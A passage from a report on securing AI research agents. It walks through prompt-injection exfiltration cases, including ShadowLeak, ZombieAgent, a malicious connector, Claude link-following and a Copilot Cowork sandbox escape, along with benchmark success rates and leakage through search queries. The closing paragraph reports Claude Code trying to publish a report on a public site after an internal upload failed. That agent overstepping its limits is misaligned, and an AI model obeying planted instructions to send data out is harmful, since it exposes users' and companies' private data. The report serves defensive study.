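A vault controls who can see a key but doesn't limit what the key can do, so the retailer needs both the vault and a key with narrow permissions. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats for likelihood and impact. In their scores, the vault reduced the risk of a key pasted into a chat from 25 to 4, but the risk of a connector with excessive rights only from 20 to 15. The PocketOS case involved both problems. A vault could have prevented the agent from finding the token if someone had moved the token there from the file where it was stored. But if the company had then registered the same token as a connector for managing domains, requests through that connector could still have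 deleted the database.

### When nobody can list the sources in advance

The main objection to narrowing access is that nobody can list the sources a research task will need before it starts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Zhou and Zhang, concludes that the first grant of access must leave room for discovery and still limit what can follow.

Most tests of these systems avoid the problem. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds along the way. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that such benchmarks can create a false sense of both security and usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. Each task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the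 agent must follow.

Agents completed far fewer tasks there with Progent. GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks without a defence and 4 with Progent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 31 to 15 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 36 to 8. Successful attacks on GPT-4o fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but partly because the agent could do so little. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its errors accumulated over a long task until it had blocked almost everything useful. CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside material, completed no tasks with any model.

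These figures probably overstate the difficulty for a company today. The models tested are well behind those available at the end of 2026, which may write better policies. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which a deployed agent could do. However, the benchmark involved only about 33 tools per task, while the retailer has 2,000 tables. The results are good evidence against relying on a policy that a model guesses from the question, but weaker evidence against granting access in stages, which can be done in three main ways.

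The agent can search a catalogue of tables, with their columns and short descriptions, without opening the data, and then request the few tables that look relevant. This would probably work for the returns question, since names like "orders", "returns" and "products" are easy to find. It would also avoid much of the early browsing that would otherwise require wide access.

The catalogue can be sensitive too. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the names of tables and columns reveal what an organisation records about people. A table called "planned store closures" reveals that closures are planned, even to someone who never opens it. The retailer can hide some entries according to the user's role, but the agent then can't learn that a hidden table exists, even when it holds the answer. Someone also has to keep the descriptions accurate. In practice, an agent won't find the data it needs in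 a table named "ops_tmp_7" with no description, and old data lakes contain many such tables.

**Looking at samples or totals first.** Totals suit the retailer's question. Monthly return rates by product line would show whether the rise is general or comes from a single line of shoes, and the agent could then ask for details of those shoes alone. But totals hide causes that nobody thought to group by, such as a fault in one batch. They also protect people poorly when groups are small, and combining many totals that are harmless on their own can reveal individual records.

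Samples show the agent what a table looks like, including free-text comments that totals cannot summarise. But a sample of real rows exposes people's data unless the retailer masks it, and a small sample can miss the cause. If returns rose by 5%, the new cause accounts for about one return in 21. The chance that 20 randomly chosen returns include none of these is (20/21)²⁰, or about 38%, in which case the agent could wrongly conclude that the table is irrelevant. A larger sample reduces this risk but exposes more people's data.

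**Widening rights on request.** The agent starts with few access rights and requests more when its findings show that it needs to look elsewhere. This is the most general of the three approaches, because it also covers causes that appear in no catalogue or total. It slows the work, since a question that should take ten minutes may have to wait until someone is available to approve a request. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval in Shi and colleagues' tests, but those were on AgentDojo, where plans seldom change. Noyan's results suggest that people would have more requests to review. If 21% of tasks lack a permission, 200 questions a day would produce at least 42 requests.

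An attacker can also cause an access request by planting text that makes an unrelated table seem important. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that has authority to grant access. A warehouse memo may be good evidence that the courier table matters, but it can't authorize the agent to open that table. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a stricter precaution for when the user changes the task, which is to clear the agent's context and derive a new policy. This keeps untrusted text away from the new policy but discards the work done so far, which in a long investigation could include the findings that justified the request.

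The retailer can grant some requests automatically so that fewer need approval. Progent allows this for chosen tools. A reasonable rule might grant access to extra tables within the user's role if the agent receives only totals, but require approval for names, email or exports. Who should give that approval is a separate problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that agents often choose a tool with more privilege than they need, and proposes that they consider privilege while planning. Such an agent would ask the database for return rates instead of downloading the orders and counting them itself. Planted text could change this preference, so the outside check would still be needed.

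Staged access works least well for email and other documents. Subject lines contain little information, there are no useful totals, and even a sample of messages exposes some people's correspondence. If only the warehouse staff discussed the change of courier, the agent has to read some of their messages or miss the cause. The retailer could limit the search to that team and the two months when returns rose, which would exclude most employees' messages. The agent would still read text from anyone who wrote to the warehouse in that time.

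## How planted instructions make an agent send data out

Anyone who can email the retailer's warehouse can give its research agent text to read. In June 2025 the security company Radware reported to OpenAI an attack that used such an email against ChatGPT's Deep Research, which Radware called ShadowLeak. The attack worked when the user had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing, even if they never opened the email or clicked anything.

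### From an email to a web request

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that starts with an email that looks like routine staff business but contains instructions formatted so that a human reader won't see them. The inbox already holds a personnel message with an employee's name and address. Later, the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and collect everything about the process for new employees. The agent reads both messages, follows the planted instructions and opens a web address on the attacker's server. The address contains the employee's details, which the attacker can then read in the server's log.

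The agent recognised Radware's first, blunt instructions as malicious and refused them. Later versions used methods that fraudsters use on people. Radware found it fairly easy to persuade the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get it to open a suspicious address. The final version worked every time in Radware's repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email from the same disclosure and reports a 50% success rate for it. Radware had submitted more than one version, which may explain the difference. Even at 50%, an attacker whose first email failed could succeed by sending another.

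Companies usually look for leaks in traffic from their own network, using web gateways, monitoring software on staff computers and browser policies. None of these could detect the ShadowLeak request, because it went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. In earlier attacks on AI assistants, the request came from the user's computer when it loaded an image from the attacker's server. Products often restricted such images to a few trusted sites, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

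Whether the retailer can detect such a leak therefore depends on where its agent runs. If it runs on the retailer's own servers, the network logs will include the request, though someone still has to pick it out from the agent's ordinary page requests. If a provider runs the agent, only the provider can see or block the request.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and acknowledged it on 3 September. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could now open an address only exactly as it had received it. On 26 September Radware reported that an attacker could get round this by supplying a set of ready-made addresses, so that the agent revealed the data by which ones it opened. Radware also used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, a feature that carries information between conversations, so that later conversations leaked as well. OpenAI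 fixed these flaws on 16 December.

Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained a stricter rule. Before the agent opens a page automatically, the system checks whether the exact address is in an index of public web addresses built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An address in the index is unlikely to contain the user's private data, because it became public independently of the conversation. If the address is not in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the visit. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because many such sites forward visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. By March 2026 the safeguard, called Safe Url, also covered searches in Deep Research.

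Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, reported an early form of this leak to OpenAI in 2023. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his site Embrace The Red, he calls the change a significant improvement but not a complete fix. An agent can still leak a little information through its choice of indexed addresses, so he suggests stopping it from opening the same address twice in a session. He also warns that a safeguard protects only the products that use it, and OpenAI had left an earlier version out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

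Users who want stronger protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and it switches off Deep Research, the research agent. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, still gives no guarantee against exfiltration, partly because the apps a company leaves enabled can carry data out.

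### A search that sends data

When Rehberger tested OpenAI's rules for custom connectors, a connector for Deep Research had to offer exactly two operations, "search" and "fetch", which gave the agent no way to change or delete anything. This looks safer than open web access, but Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* examines whether data could still leave through these operations. Rehberger built a connector that met the rules and logged everything the agent sent to it. He planted instructions in the description that tells the agent what the connector does, and in some tickets in Linear, a service software teams use to track their work. With both his connector and Linear enabled, he then asked for a table of all open issues.

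The agent sent ticket contents to his connector as search queries. One query combined details of a live service with credentials, all gathered from several tickets. The connector was read-only, but every search sends text to whoever runs the source, and that text can include anything the agent has read elsewhere.

Another ticket contained planted instructions left over from Rehberger's test of a different product. They also influenced Deep Research, which began looking for a way to post a message in Slack. Planted text can evidently remain in a company's records and affect an agent it wasn't written for.

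This was a demonstration with no success rate, and OpenAI may have changed the product since. But the route it used is part of the product's design. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could send information to connected apps and use what it found there in web searches. Users could follow the queries in an activity panel, but a research task often ran for more than ten minutes, and few people would watch throughout. If the retailer connected a courier's tracking service, the courier would receive the agent's queries and might also write the description the agent reads.

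### Tests of how often agents obey

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such attacks succeed against 28 models. Each model had one tool for searching a company's documents, which contained a secret about a fictional "Project Alpha", and another for reading web pages. The user asked for a summary of a blog post with invisible instructions in it, and an attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server. The researchers wrote the instructions in 89 ways and used each in its original form and 11 altered forms, which made 1,068 attempts per model.

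The success rate was 72.4% for Grok 4 and 29.1% for Mercury, the next most vulnerable model. It was zero for six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. The number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) explained little of the difference. Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, leaked the secret in 10.1% of attempts, while gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion, leaked it in 1.0%. Models from the same company tended to be about equally vulnerable. Rall and colleagues attribute much of the difference to training, and note that OpenAI trains its models to give instructions from some sources priority over others. Several of the most successful texts had been public since 2023.

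The test made the attack easier because the agent had no defences apart from the model's own and the researchers sent it straight to the malicious page. But a real attacker could retry each text and adapt it to the model, which the researchers did not do. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between models that faced identical attacks is more useful, because it means a company's choice of model can matter a great deal.

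*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a user could notice the leak. Many assistants automatically preview a link by copying the page's title, description and text into the model's context. The researchers planted instructions in these parts of a page and asked an agent to summarise it. The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had a secret in its context. It contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked normal.

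In half of the 480 runs, the instructions told the agent to spread the secret over several requests. The agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% of the other half. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26% of them, compared with 97%, so a filter that inspects requests one at a time would have caught fewer leaks. These leak figures need some caution because Lan and colleagues also report that sensitive data appeared within the first three requests less often than in the first request alone, which is impossible under their own definition.

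Lan and colleagues also compared defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model never to obey web content cut the rate of contact from 100% to 66.7%. Marking outside text as untrusted made no difference on its own, and using both defences cut the rate to 56.7%. A list of permitted domains stopped every request, which was inevitable because the researchers had chosen an attacker's domain that was not on the list. The result still illustrates the advantage of a control outside the model. The percentages are a poor guide to current products, because the model was weak and the researchers deliberately made the conditions easy for the attacker.

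### Claude and Copilot Cowork in 2026

Anthropic had a rule for its Claude chatbot that resembled OpenAI's first repair. Claude's web-fetch tool could open an address only if the user had entered it, Claude's search tool had returned it, or a page the tool had already opened linked to it (Willison, 2026). Ayush Paul used the last of these conditions in an attack he published on 9 July 2026, according to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*. A fake coffee shop's website led Claude through a series of links, and the path it took revealed the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from earlier conversations.

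Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had fetched. The fix makes research harder, because the agent can no longer open a study cited in a report unless a search also returns that study.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's email, files and chats, normally asks for approval before it sends a message. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed in May 2026 that the agent didn't ask when the recipient was its own user. PromptArmor planted five lines of instructions in a skill. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, the agent sent the user a message containing an externally hosted image. The image's address included download links that worked for anyone who had them. Opening the message sent those links to the attacker's server,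 so the attacker could download the files.

The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, which found and leaked more documents. That model is more capable than some of those the automatic setting used. PromptArmor describes the problem as a design risk and doesn't mention a fix by Microsoft. Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but staff can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Office apps.

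PromptArmor found a second flaw in the sandbox, the closed environment in which Copilot Cowork runs code. The sandbox was supposed to have no access to outside networks, but a file service outside it would fetch any web address on request. Malicious code in a skill could use this service to receive commands and send back the results, and it kept running after the user pressed stop. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, the company told Microsoft about the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with the problem.

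### Shared conditions, different exits

| Case | Who could plant the text or code | What carried the data out | Vendor's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Anyone who could email the user | An address to which the agent added the data | ChatGPT could no longer add to addresses |
| ZombieAgent | Anyone who could email the user or share a file | The agent's choice among ready-made addresses | OpenAI fixed it in December 2025 |
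| Rehberger's connector | Anyone who could write a ticket or run a connector | A search query | None reported |
| Claude web fetch | The owner of a website | The agent's path through a series of links | Claude could no longer follow links on fetched pages |
| Copilot Cowork messages | The author of a skill | An image in a message to the user | None reported |
| Copilot Cowork sandbox | The author of a skill | A file service outside the sandbox | Microsoft confirmed a fix in August 2026 |

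In every case, the agent had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. The attacker never logged in to the victim's account. The user had made an ordinary request, and nobody approved the transfer. The instructions were hidden in emails, files, tickets, web pages and skills, and they could also be hidden in a cell of the company's own database.

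The ways data gets out vary much more, and new ones keep appearing. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* describes another, which uses the link previews that chat apps such as Slack generate as soon as a link appears in a message. If an agent has written private data into the link, the preview sends that data out without anyone clicking.

### How much it helps to close an exit

Lists of approved destinations are a common way to block many routes for sending data out at once, but they fail if an outsider can collect data at any destination on the list. Willison describes a case in which Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains. One of these was Anthropic's own service, so an attacker with an account there could have the agent upload files to that account. Salesforce had approved a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers registered it themselves. Microsoft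 365 Copilot was allowed to contact Bing, and UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* reports that the security company Varonis used Bing's image search to pass data to an outside server. Microsoft has fixed that flaw.

Closing exits is useful even though attackers find others, because a narrower exit limits how much data they can take. If an agent can only choose one of N permitted addresses, each choice conveys at most log₂ N bits. With 1,000 addresses, that is about 10 bits per request. A random password of twelve letters and digits contains about 71 bits, so the agent could send it in eight requests. A customer table with a million rows of 100 bytes each contains 800 million bits, which would take about 80 million requests. The restriction would therefore protect the retailer's customer table from bulk export far better than it would protect a password.

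The benefit disappears if a short secret gives access to the large dataset. The Copilot Cowork message carried only a few links, but each gave the attacker a whole file. Restrictions on outgoing requests therefore help most when the agent can't read passwords or create links that anyone can open. Rules that still apply to data after the agent has read it would address the shared conditions more directly, because they can keep private records out of any outgoing request.

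### Injection success rates in 2026

A company could rely less on these restrictions if models reliably ignored planted text. The best models now ignore it in most tests. The table gives figures from Anthropic and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and setting | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with an automated check on actions | Trajectory Labs, July 2026: 72 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 0% |
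| The latest Claude models, without the check | Same | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's automated review | Same | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the review | Same | 19.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | Anthropic's system card: 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test: up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |

Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test but did not see the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. The testers ran the models in the two companies' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with the same browser connection, and did not test the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. They had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the table. OpenAI released a new version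 of its automated review soon afterwards, and both companies have since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to planted instructions improved again in those two models.

Even if all 720 attempts were independent, no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for attacks of this kind. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

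Results also depend heavily on how often the attacker can try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that earlier model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be about 99%. It is lower probably because some attacks failed however often they were repeated and others were quite likely to succeed. Gray Swan's figures after 15 attempts are far lower, at 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The setting also matters. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but that 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface with its safeguards on.

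Researchers who study one product closely can still succeed much more often than these tests suggest. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. Anthropic told him the product was working as designed. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and it recommends designing agents to limit the harm a successful attack can do.

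An attacker could send the same email to 400 of the retailer's staff who use the agent. If each copy independently had a 0.09% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 30%. In practice the copies would tend to succeed or fail together, so the outcome would depend mostly on whether the attacker had found one of the few texts that still work on that model.

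## What an agent discloses without being attacked

An agent can disclose private data through an ordinary web search, even if nobody has planted instructions in what it reads. Suppose the retailer's agent finds that returns of one line of shoes rose from 8% to 13% after the retailer changed couriers, then checks whether other shops have had the same problem. If it searches for the retailer's name, the courier's name and "shoe returns 13%", the search company receives a figure the retailer has never published. A search for "footwear returns after changing delivery company" would probably find mostly the same pages.

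### Queries shaped by private documents

Microsoft gives examples of the queries that its Copilot assistant sends to the Bing search engine. In one, a user asks Copilot to summarize an internal strategy document about clean energy and check whether a company called Fabrikam has announced a similar approach. Copilot identifies the document's main theme and searches for "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements". In another, the user mentions a possible acquisition of Fabrikam, and Copilot searches for Fabrikam's strategy and financials. None of these queries quotes a private document, but someone who knew which company had sent the queries about strategy and financials could start to suspect a takeover.

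Microsoft removes the identifiers of the user and the organisation from a Copilot query before it reaches Bing. It also promises not to use these queries for advertising or to train AI models. However, its standard data-protection addendum does not apply to them, and neither does its commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU. Removing the identifiers gives little protection if the agent has written the company's name in the query. Users can view the exact query afterwards, which helps them notice a disclosure but not prevent it.

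### What a series of searches reveals

Cumulative disclosure is what a series of outputs reveals together, beyond what each reveals alone. It is a familiar problem with answers to database queries, and *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured it in research agents' searches. The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of two to seven short questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Some answers are in a company's internal files and others are on public web pages, and 790 of the tasks require both.

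The observer in these tests sees the agent's web queries in order and nothing else. It has no access to the internal files, the searches within them, the model's reasoning or the final answer. A search provider, a logging service or a browser extension could be in this position. A language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, played the observer and tried to work out three things:

- **Intent:** which questions the agent was researching.
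- **Answers:** the answers to specific questions about the company's private documents, when given those questions.
- **Full information:** true private facts about the company, without any questions as a guide.

The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one private answer or fact wholly or partly right, whether or not the agent meant to reveal it.

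In one example, the agent has to find out how much online traffic grew in 2020 at Lee's Market, a fictional food retailer. It searches the web twice for the figure, which reveals the question but not the answer. The answer, 15%, comes from an internal document. The next question depends on that number and might be in which year Instagram's content share was 15%. The agent's third search therefore contains the figure but has no obvious connection with Lee's Market. An observer who sees all three searches can infer that 15% is how much the retailer's online traffic grew.

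The first two searches did not help because the agent searched the public web for a number that was in the company's own files. If it had checked those files first, an outsider would have learned little from the third search.

Some leaks in the benchmark need no such inference. While researching MediConn Solutions, a fictional healthcare company, an agent revealed almost an entire fact in a single query, which combined the company's name, a reduction in consultation time and the figure 15%.

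### Training an agent to search discreetly

Gurung and colleagues tried to reduce leakage in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They tested each version on 344 tasks about a company they had kept out of training.

| Version of the model | Tasks solved | Privacy leakage | Intent leakage | Full-information leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 11.7% |
| Original, with a privacy instruction | 44.5% | 25.5% | 39.1% | 7.8% |
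| Trained for the task alone | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 0.6% |

The privacy instruction warned the model that outsiders might see its web searches. It reduced leakage mainly by making the model search less, which may be why the model also solved fewer tasks. Its effect on other models varied. Leakage from Gemma4-31B-IT, a larger open model, fell from 9.7% to 1.9%, while leakage from StepFun-3.5-Flash barely changed, from 39.6% to 39.9%. Gemma also solved the most tasks of the six models tested, so a company may gain more from choosing a different model than from rewording its instructions.

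The training used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training for the task alone rewarded the model for searching the right kind of source and finding the right document. The model learned to send 7.4 web queries per task instead of 3.8, and each extra query gave the observer more information.

Privacy-aware training added a penalty for revealing searches. Comparing every query with all the company's documents would have been too expensive, so Gurung and colleagues trained a second small model to estimate the probability that a set of queries leaks something private. Call this estimate P. The agent plans its web queries in batches, and *w*ᵢ is the latest batch. The direct penalty depends on that batch alone:

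c_direct = max(0, P(*w*ᵢ) − τ)

The threshold τ is 0.5, so a batch costs nothing unless the second model considers a leak more likely than not. The cumulative penalty also takes earlier searches into account. Let *W*ᵢ be all the batches for the previous question and the current one, up to and including *w*ᵢ:

c_mosaic = max(0, P(*W*ᵢ) − max(P(*W*ᵢ without *w*ᵢ), τ))

This measures how much the latest batch adds to what an observer could already infer. The model loses the larger of the two amounts from its score:

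r_privacy = −max(c_direct, c_mosaic)

Suppose the estimated leak probability is 0.3 for the earlier searches, 0.2 for the new batch alone, and 0.8 for both together. The direct penalty is zero because 0.2 is below the threshold. The cumulative penalty is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the model is still penalized for a batch that makes a leak likely when combined with the earlier searches. If the earlier searches had already reached 0.7, the penalty for the new batch would be only 0.1.

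Before the penalty, which is at most 0.5, a search scores 1.25 if it finds the needed document and 0.25 if it looks in the right kind of source but doesn't find it. A revealing search that succeeds therefore still scores at least 0.75, more than a discreet one that fails, and a discreet search that succeeds scores highest. This may explain why the model became more private with almost no loss of performance.

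Both penalties were needed to bring leakage down to 6.5%. It was 15.1% with the direct penalty alone and 14.5% with a version that penalised only what a batch revealed in combination with others. The trained model sent more web queries than the original model, at 5.1 per task, but worded them differently. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

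### Removing details before a query leaves

Few companies can retrain the model they use, but any company that controls its agent's search tool can edit queries before sending them. Gurung and colleagues tested two filters that delete names, dates, figures and similar items from queries. The narrower filter removed only the company's name and items the agent had seen in internal documents. It cut the original model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of tasks solved. The broader filter removed every such item it recognised. Leakage fell to 3.8%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 48.7% to 42.5%.

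The filters also reduced the privacy-trained model's leakage. With the narrower filter, leakage fell to 2.0% and the model solved 57.5% of tasks. With the broader one, leakage fell to 1.1% and the model solved 52.6%. For the retailer, the narrower filter looks like the better starting point, since it takes few resources and reduces usefulness only slightly. It would still remove the courier's name if the agent had learned it from a warehouse email, even when the agent needed that name to find news about delivery problems.

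Deleting names can also miss words that are revealing only in context. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's full name and address, which suggests that the user has cancer, even though the service needs only the city. A filter that looks for patterns such as phone numbers would miss the hospital's name, and one that blocked the request would leave the user without a forecast.

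Li and Xu built a program that rewrites such requests, in this case to "New York, NY". It removes unnecessary details, makes them more general, shortens them or replaces them with invented values. In a test on 307 requests, it reduced their measure of disclosed private information by 81–92%, and all the requests still worked. However, the measure counts only private items the program detects. In a separate test, the program's basic version recognised only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and some of what it missed would still reach the outside service.

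Stand-ins are suited to private data that has to come back to the agent. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) studied what coding agents send to the company that runs their model. Replacing private details with generic placeholders cut task success to 2.5%, because the model lost structural information it needed. Consistent stand-ins of the right type, which a local program turned back into the real values, kept success close to the original level. This would not work for a web search about a real courier, because a search engine can't find news about an invented name.

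### Separating public and private research

OpenAI advises developers who use its deep research models with sensitive data to split the work into two runs. The first researches the public web without access to private data, and the second uses the private data without access to the web. The web queries can't contain private facts because the agent hasn't read any yet.

The retailer could use the first run to collect common causes of rising returns and the second to test them against its own records. But if the second run showed that the rise began with a change of courier, the agent couldn't look up that courier. Many of the MosaicLeaks tasks would also be impossible, because the agent needs a private answer before it knows what to search for. A person could read the internal findings and start another public search in more general words. This keeps the separation, but the person has to notice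 which details are sensitive.

The same guidance requires developers to switch off approval for the search and fetch tools of connectors used with these models. OpenAI reasons that human review adds less value because both tools only read data. This reasoning is weak for disclosure, as Rehberger's test with a read-only connector showed. OpenAI does recommend that developers log and review what the agent sends to outside services, and screen searches if the agent has already read sensitive data.

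### Stronger and weaker observers

The leakage figures in MosaicLeaks depend on how capable the observer is. StepFun-3.5-Flash served as the observer, judged its success, wrote the list of private facts and supplied the examples for training the privacy penalty. Gurung and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge. Leakage rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the original model and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the privacy-trained model. Leakage from the model trained only for the task reached 75.7%.

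Opus also identified what the privacy-trained model was researching in 75.7% of tasks, although StepFun did so in only 19.0%. The training therefore hid facts much better than it hid the subject of the research. A retailer trying to hide its return rate could benefit from such training, but it would protect a company investigating a takeover target much less, because the company's interest in the target is itself the secret.

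Other features of the test probably make leakage look more common than it would be in practice. The observer receives every query from one task, in order, with no other traffic mixed in. Gurung and colleagues also discarded many candidate questions that a model could search for without using the private answer from the previous step. The study was also narrow, with documents describing only three synthetic companies and trained models of at most 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well privacy-aware training would work on the much larger models that companies use. With Gemma-3-4B-IT, another small model, this training raised leakage from 0.7% to 3.7%. Before the training, the model had leaked little because it hardly searched the web, and it had solved only 7.4% of tasks.

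An observer who cannot read an agent's queries may still learn what it is working on. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on a user's own computer. For each request, the agents visited 70–140 website domains in quick succession. An internet provider can usually see the domains' names and the timing of visits, but not the pages or search terms. From this information, a model recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' requests, by the researchers' own similarity measure. The model often got the gist of a request, but not its exact words.

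The attack still worked when 40% of the visits were hidden. Decoy requests and limits on the range of sites the agent visits reduced its success by an average of 29%. The attack assumes that the user has no virtual private network and that domain name lookups are unencrypted. If a vendor runs the retailer's agent on its own servers, the retailer's internet service provider sees none of these visits.

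Filters on outgoing text cannot prevent this kind of disclosure, because the agent's choice of sites reveals the information. *SPILLage* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that operate websites for a user. An agent's clicks and choice of product filters can reveal private facts even if the agent never types them.

### Forwarding more than the user meant to share

Agents also overshare when they pass data from one tool to another. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment from a transaction record. The tool that reads the file returns the whole record, and the agent then emails the auditor extra details from it, including the credit card number and security code.

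Lin and colleagues call this data over-exposure and define it with four sets of data. D_total is everything the agent retrieved, and D_trans is the part it sent to an outsider. D_int is what the user meant to share, and D_nec is anything else the task could not do without. The over-exposed data is then:

D_OE = (D_trans ∖ (D_int ∪ D_nec)) ∩ D_total

In the example, the date and amount belong to D_int. The card number and security code are over-exposed because the user didn't ask the agent to send them and the auditor didn't need them for the task.

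AgentRaft is a program that looks for such cases before an agent goes into use:

1. It maps which tools can pass data to which others, first by comparing the types of data they accept and return, then by asking a language model whether each link makes sense.
2. It finds every path from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data to an outsider. For each path, it writes realistic requests that specify which fields the user wants to share.
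3. It runs the requests and tracks each field through the tools, even if the agent rewords it. Three language models vote on whether the task would have failed without each extra field.

In a first test on four purpose-built agents, AgentRaft reported over-exposure on 319 of 474 paths, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of these reports (92.48%). Lin and colleagues then tested five existing agents, all running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tried up to five requests on each path and found over-exposure on 759 of the 2,337 paths that the agents completed (32.48%). The rate per request was 26.31%. In the runs where over-exposure occurred, 79.57% of the fields sent were unnecessary.

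The agent software made a large difference even though the model was the same. Claude Code overshared in 11.67% of requests, Hermes in 23.43%, OpenClaw in 30.62%, Gemini CLI in 32.18% and Codex in 33.60%. Lin and colleagues suggest the cause may be how much retrieved material each agent keeps, summarises or forwards. These figures are not a reliable ranking of the products as sold, because companies usually run Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with their makers' own models.

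The rate was also much higher for social platforms (41.83%) than for data management and analysis (4.70%), the setting closest to the retailer's question. This is encouraging for research agents, although the requests were written to exercise particular paths, so the rates do not show how often ordinary users would encounter the problem. When oversharing happened in data work, about 87% of the fields sent were unnecessary, so a rare mistake could still expose most of a record.

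Suppose the store manager asks the agent to email a shoe supplier the return rate for the supplier's products. If the agent has opened the full returns table, it may also attach customers' names and addresses. It couldn't do so if the database had given it only monthly totals. Narrow access helps even when everyone involved is honest, because it doesn't rely on the agent to decide which customer data to leave out.

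An agent may also retrieve private data that the request did not call for. In an example from *OverAct* (2026), a patient asks when their next appointment is, and the agent could fetch medication lists, laboratory results or past diagnoses. Nothing has left the system at that point, but any later search or message could include this data.

### A report on its way to a public site

Anthropic reports that Claude Code nearly disclosed a whole document during the company's own use of it. When the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

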